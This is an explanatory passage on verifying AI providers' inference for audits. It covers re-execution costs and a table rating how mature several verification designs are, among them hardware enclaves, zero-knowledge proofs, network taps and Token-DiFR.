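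Re-execution itself is cheap. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens, and checking finished text is faster than generating it. Rerunning a sample of 10,000 conversations with 2,000 tokens each would probably cost less than $100. Providers also have their own reasons to adopt re-execution, such as catching bugs. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had gone unnoticed for weeks and sometimes made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

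### How close these designs are to use

| Design | Stage | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Enclaves with attestation | In commercial use | Companies rent them out |
| Auditor in a box | Prototype | Example plans run in a real enclave, without proper user security |
| ZkAudit | Research prototype | Small image classifiers and a film recommender |
| Zero-knowledge proofs for language models | Research prototypes | One pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in 803 seconds |
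| Interactive proofs about distributions | Theory | Mathematical proofs |
| Attested gateway for audit logs | Idea | Enclaves and commitments exist separately |
| Network taps with a sealed room | Proposal | Taps are in use elsewhere, but the full system isn't |
| Token-DiFR | Open-source software | Tests on three open models |

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits whose results others may want to recheck later without trusting any hardware. For continuous traffic, it recommends proofs about a random sample, and it recommends enclaves where the parties trust the hardware. In that case, a provider could use an enclave to monitor all its traffic every day and produce zero-knowledge proofs only for the few thousand conversations in an annual audit.
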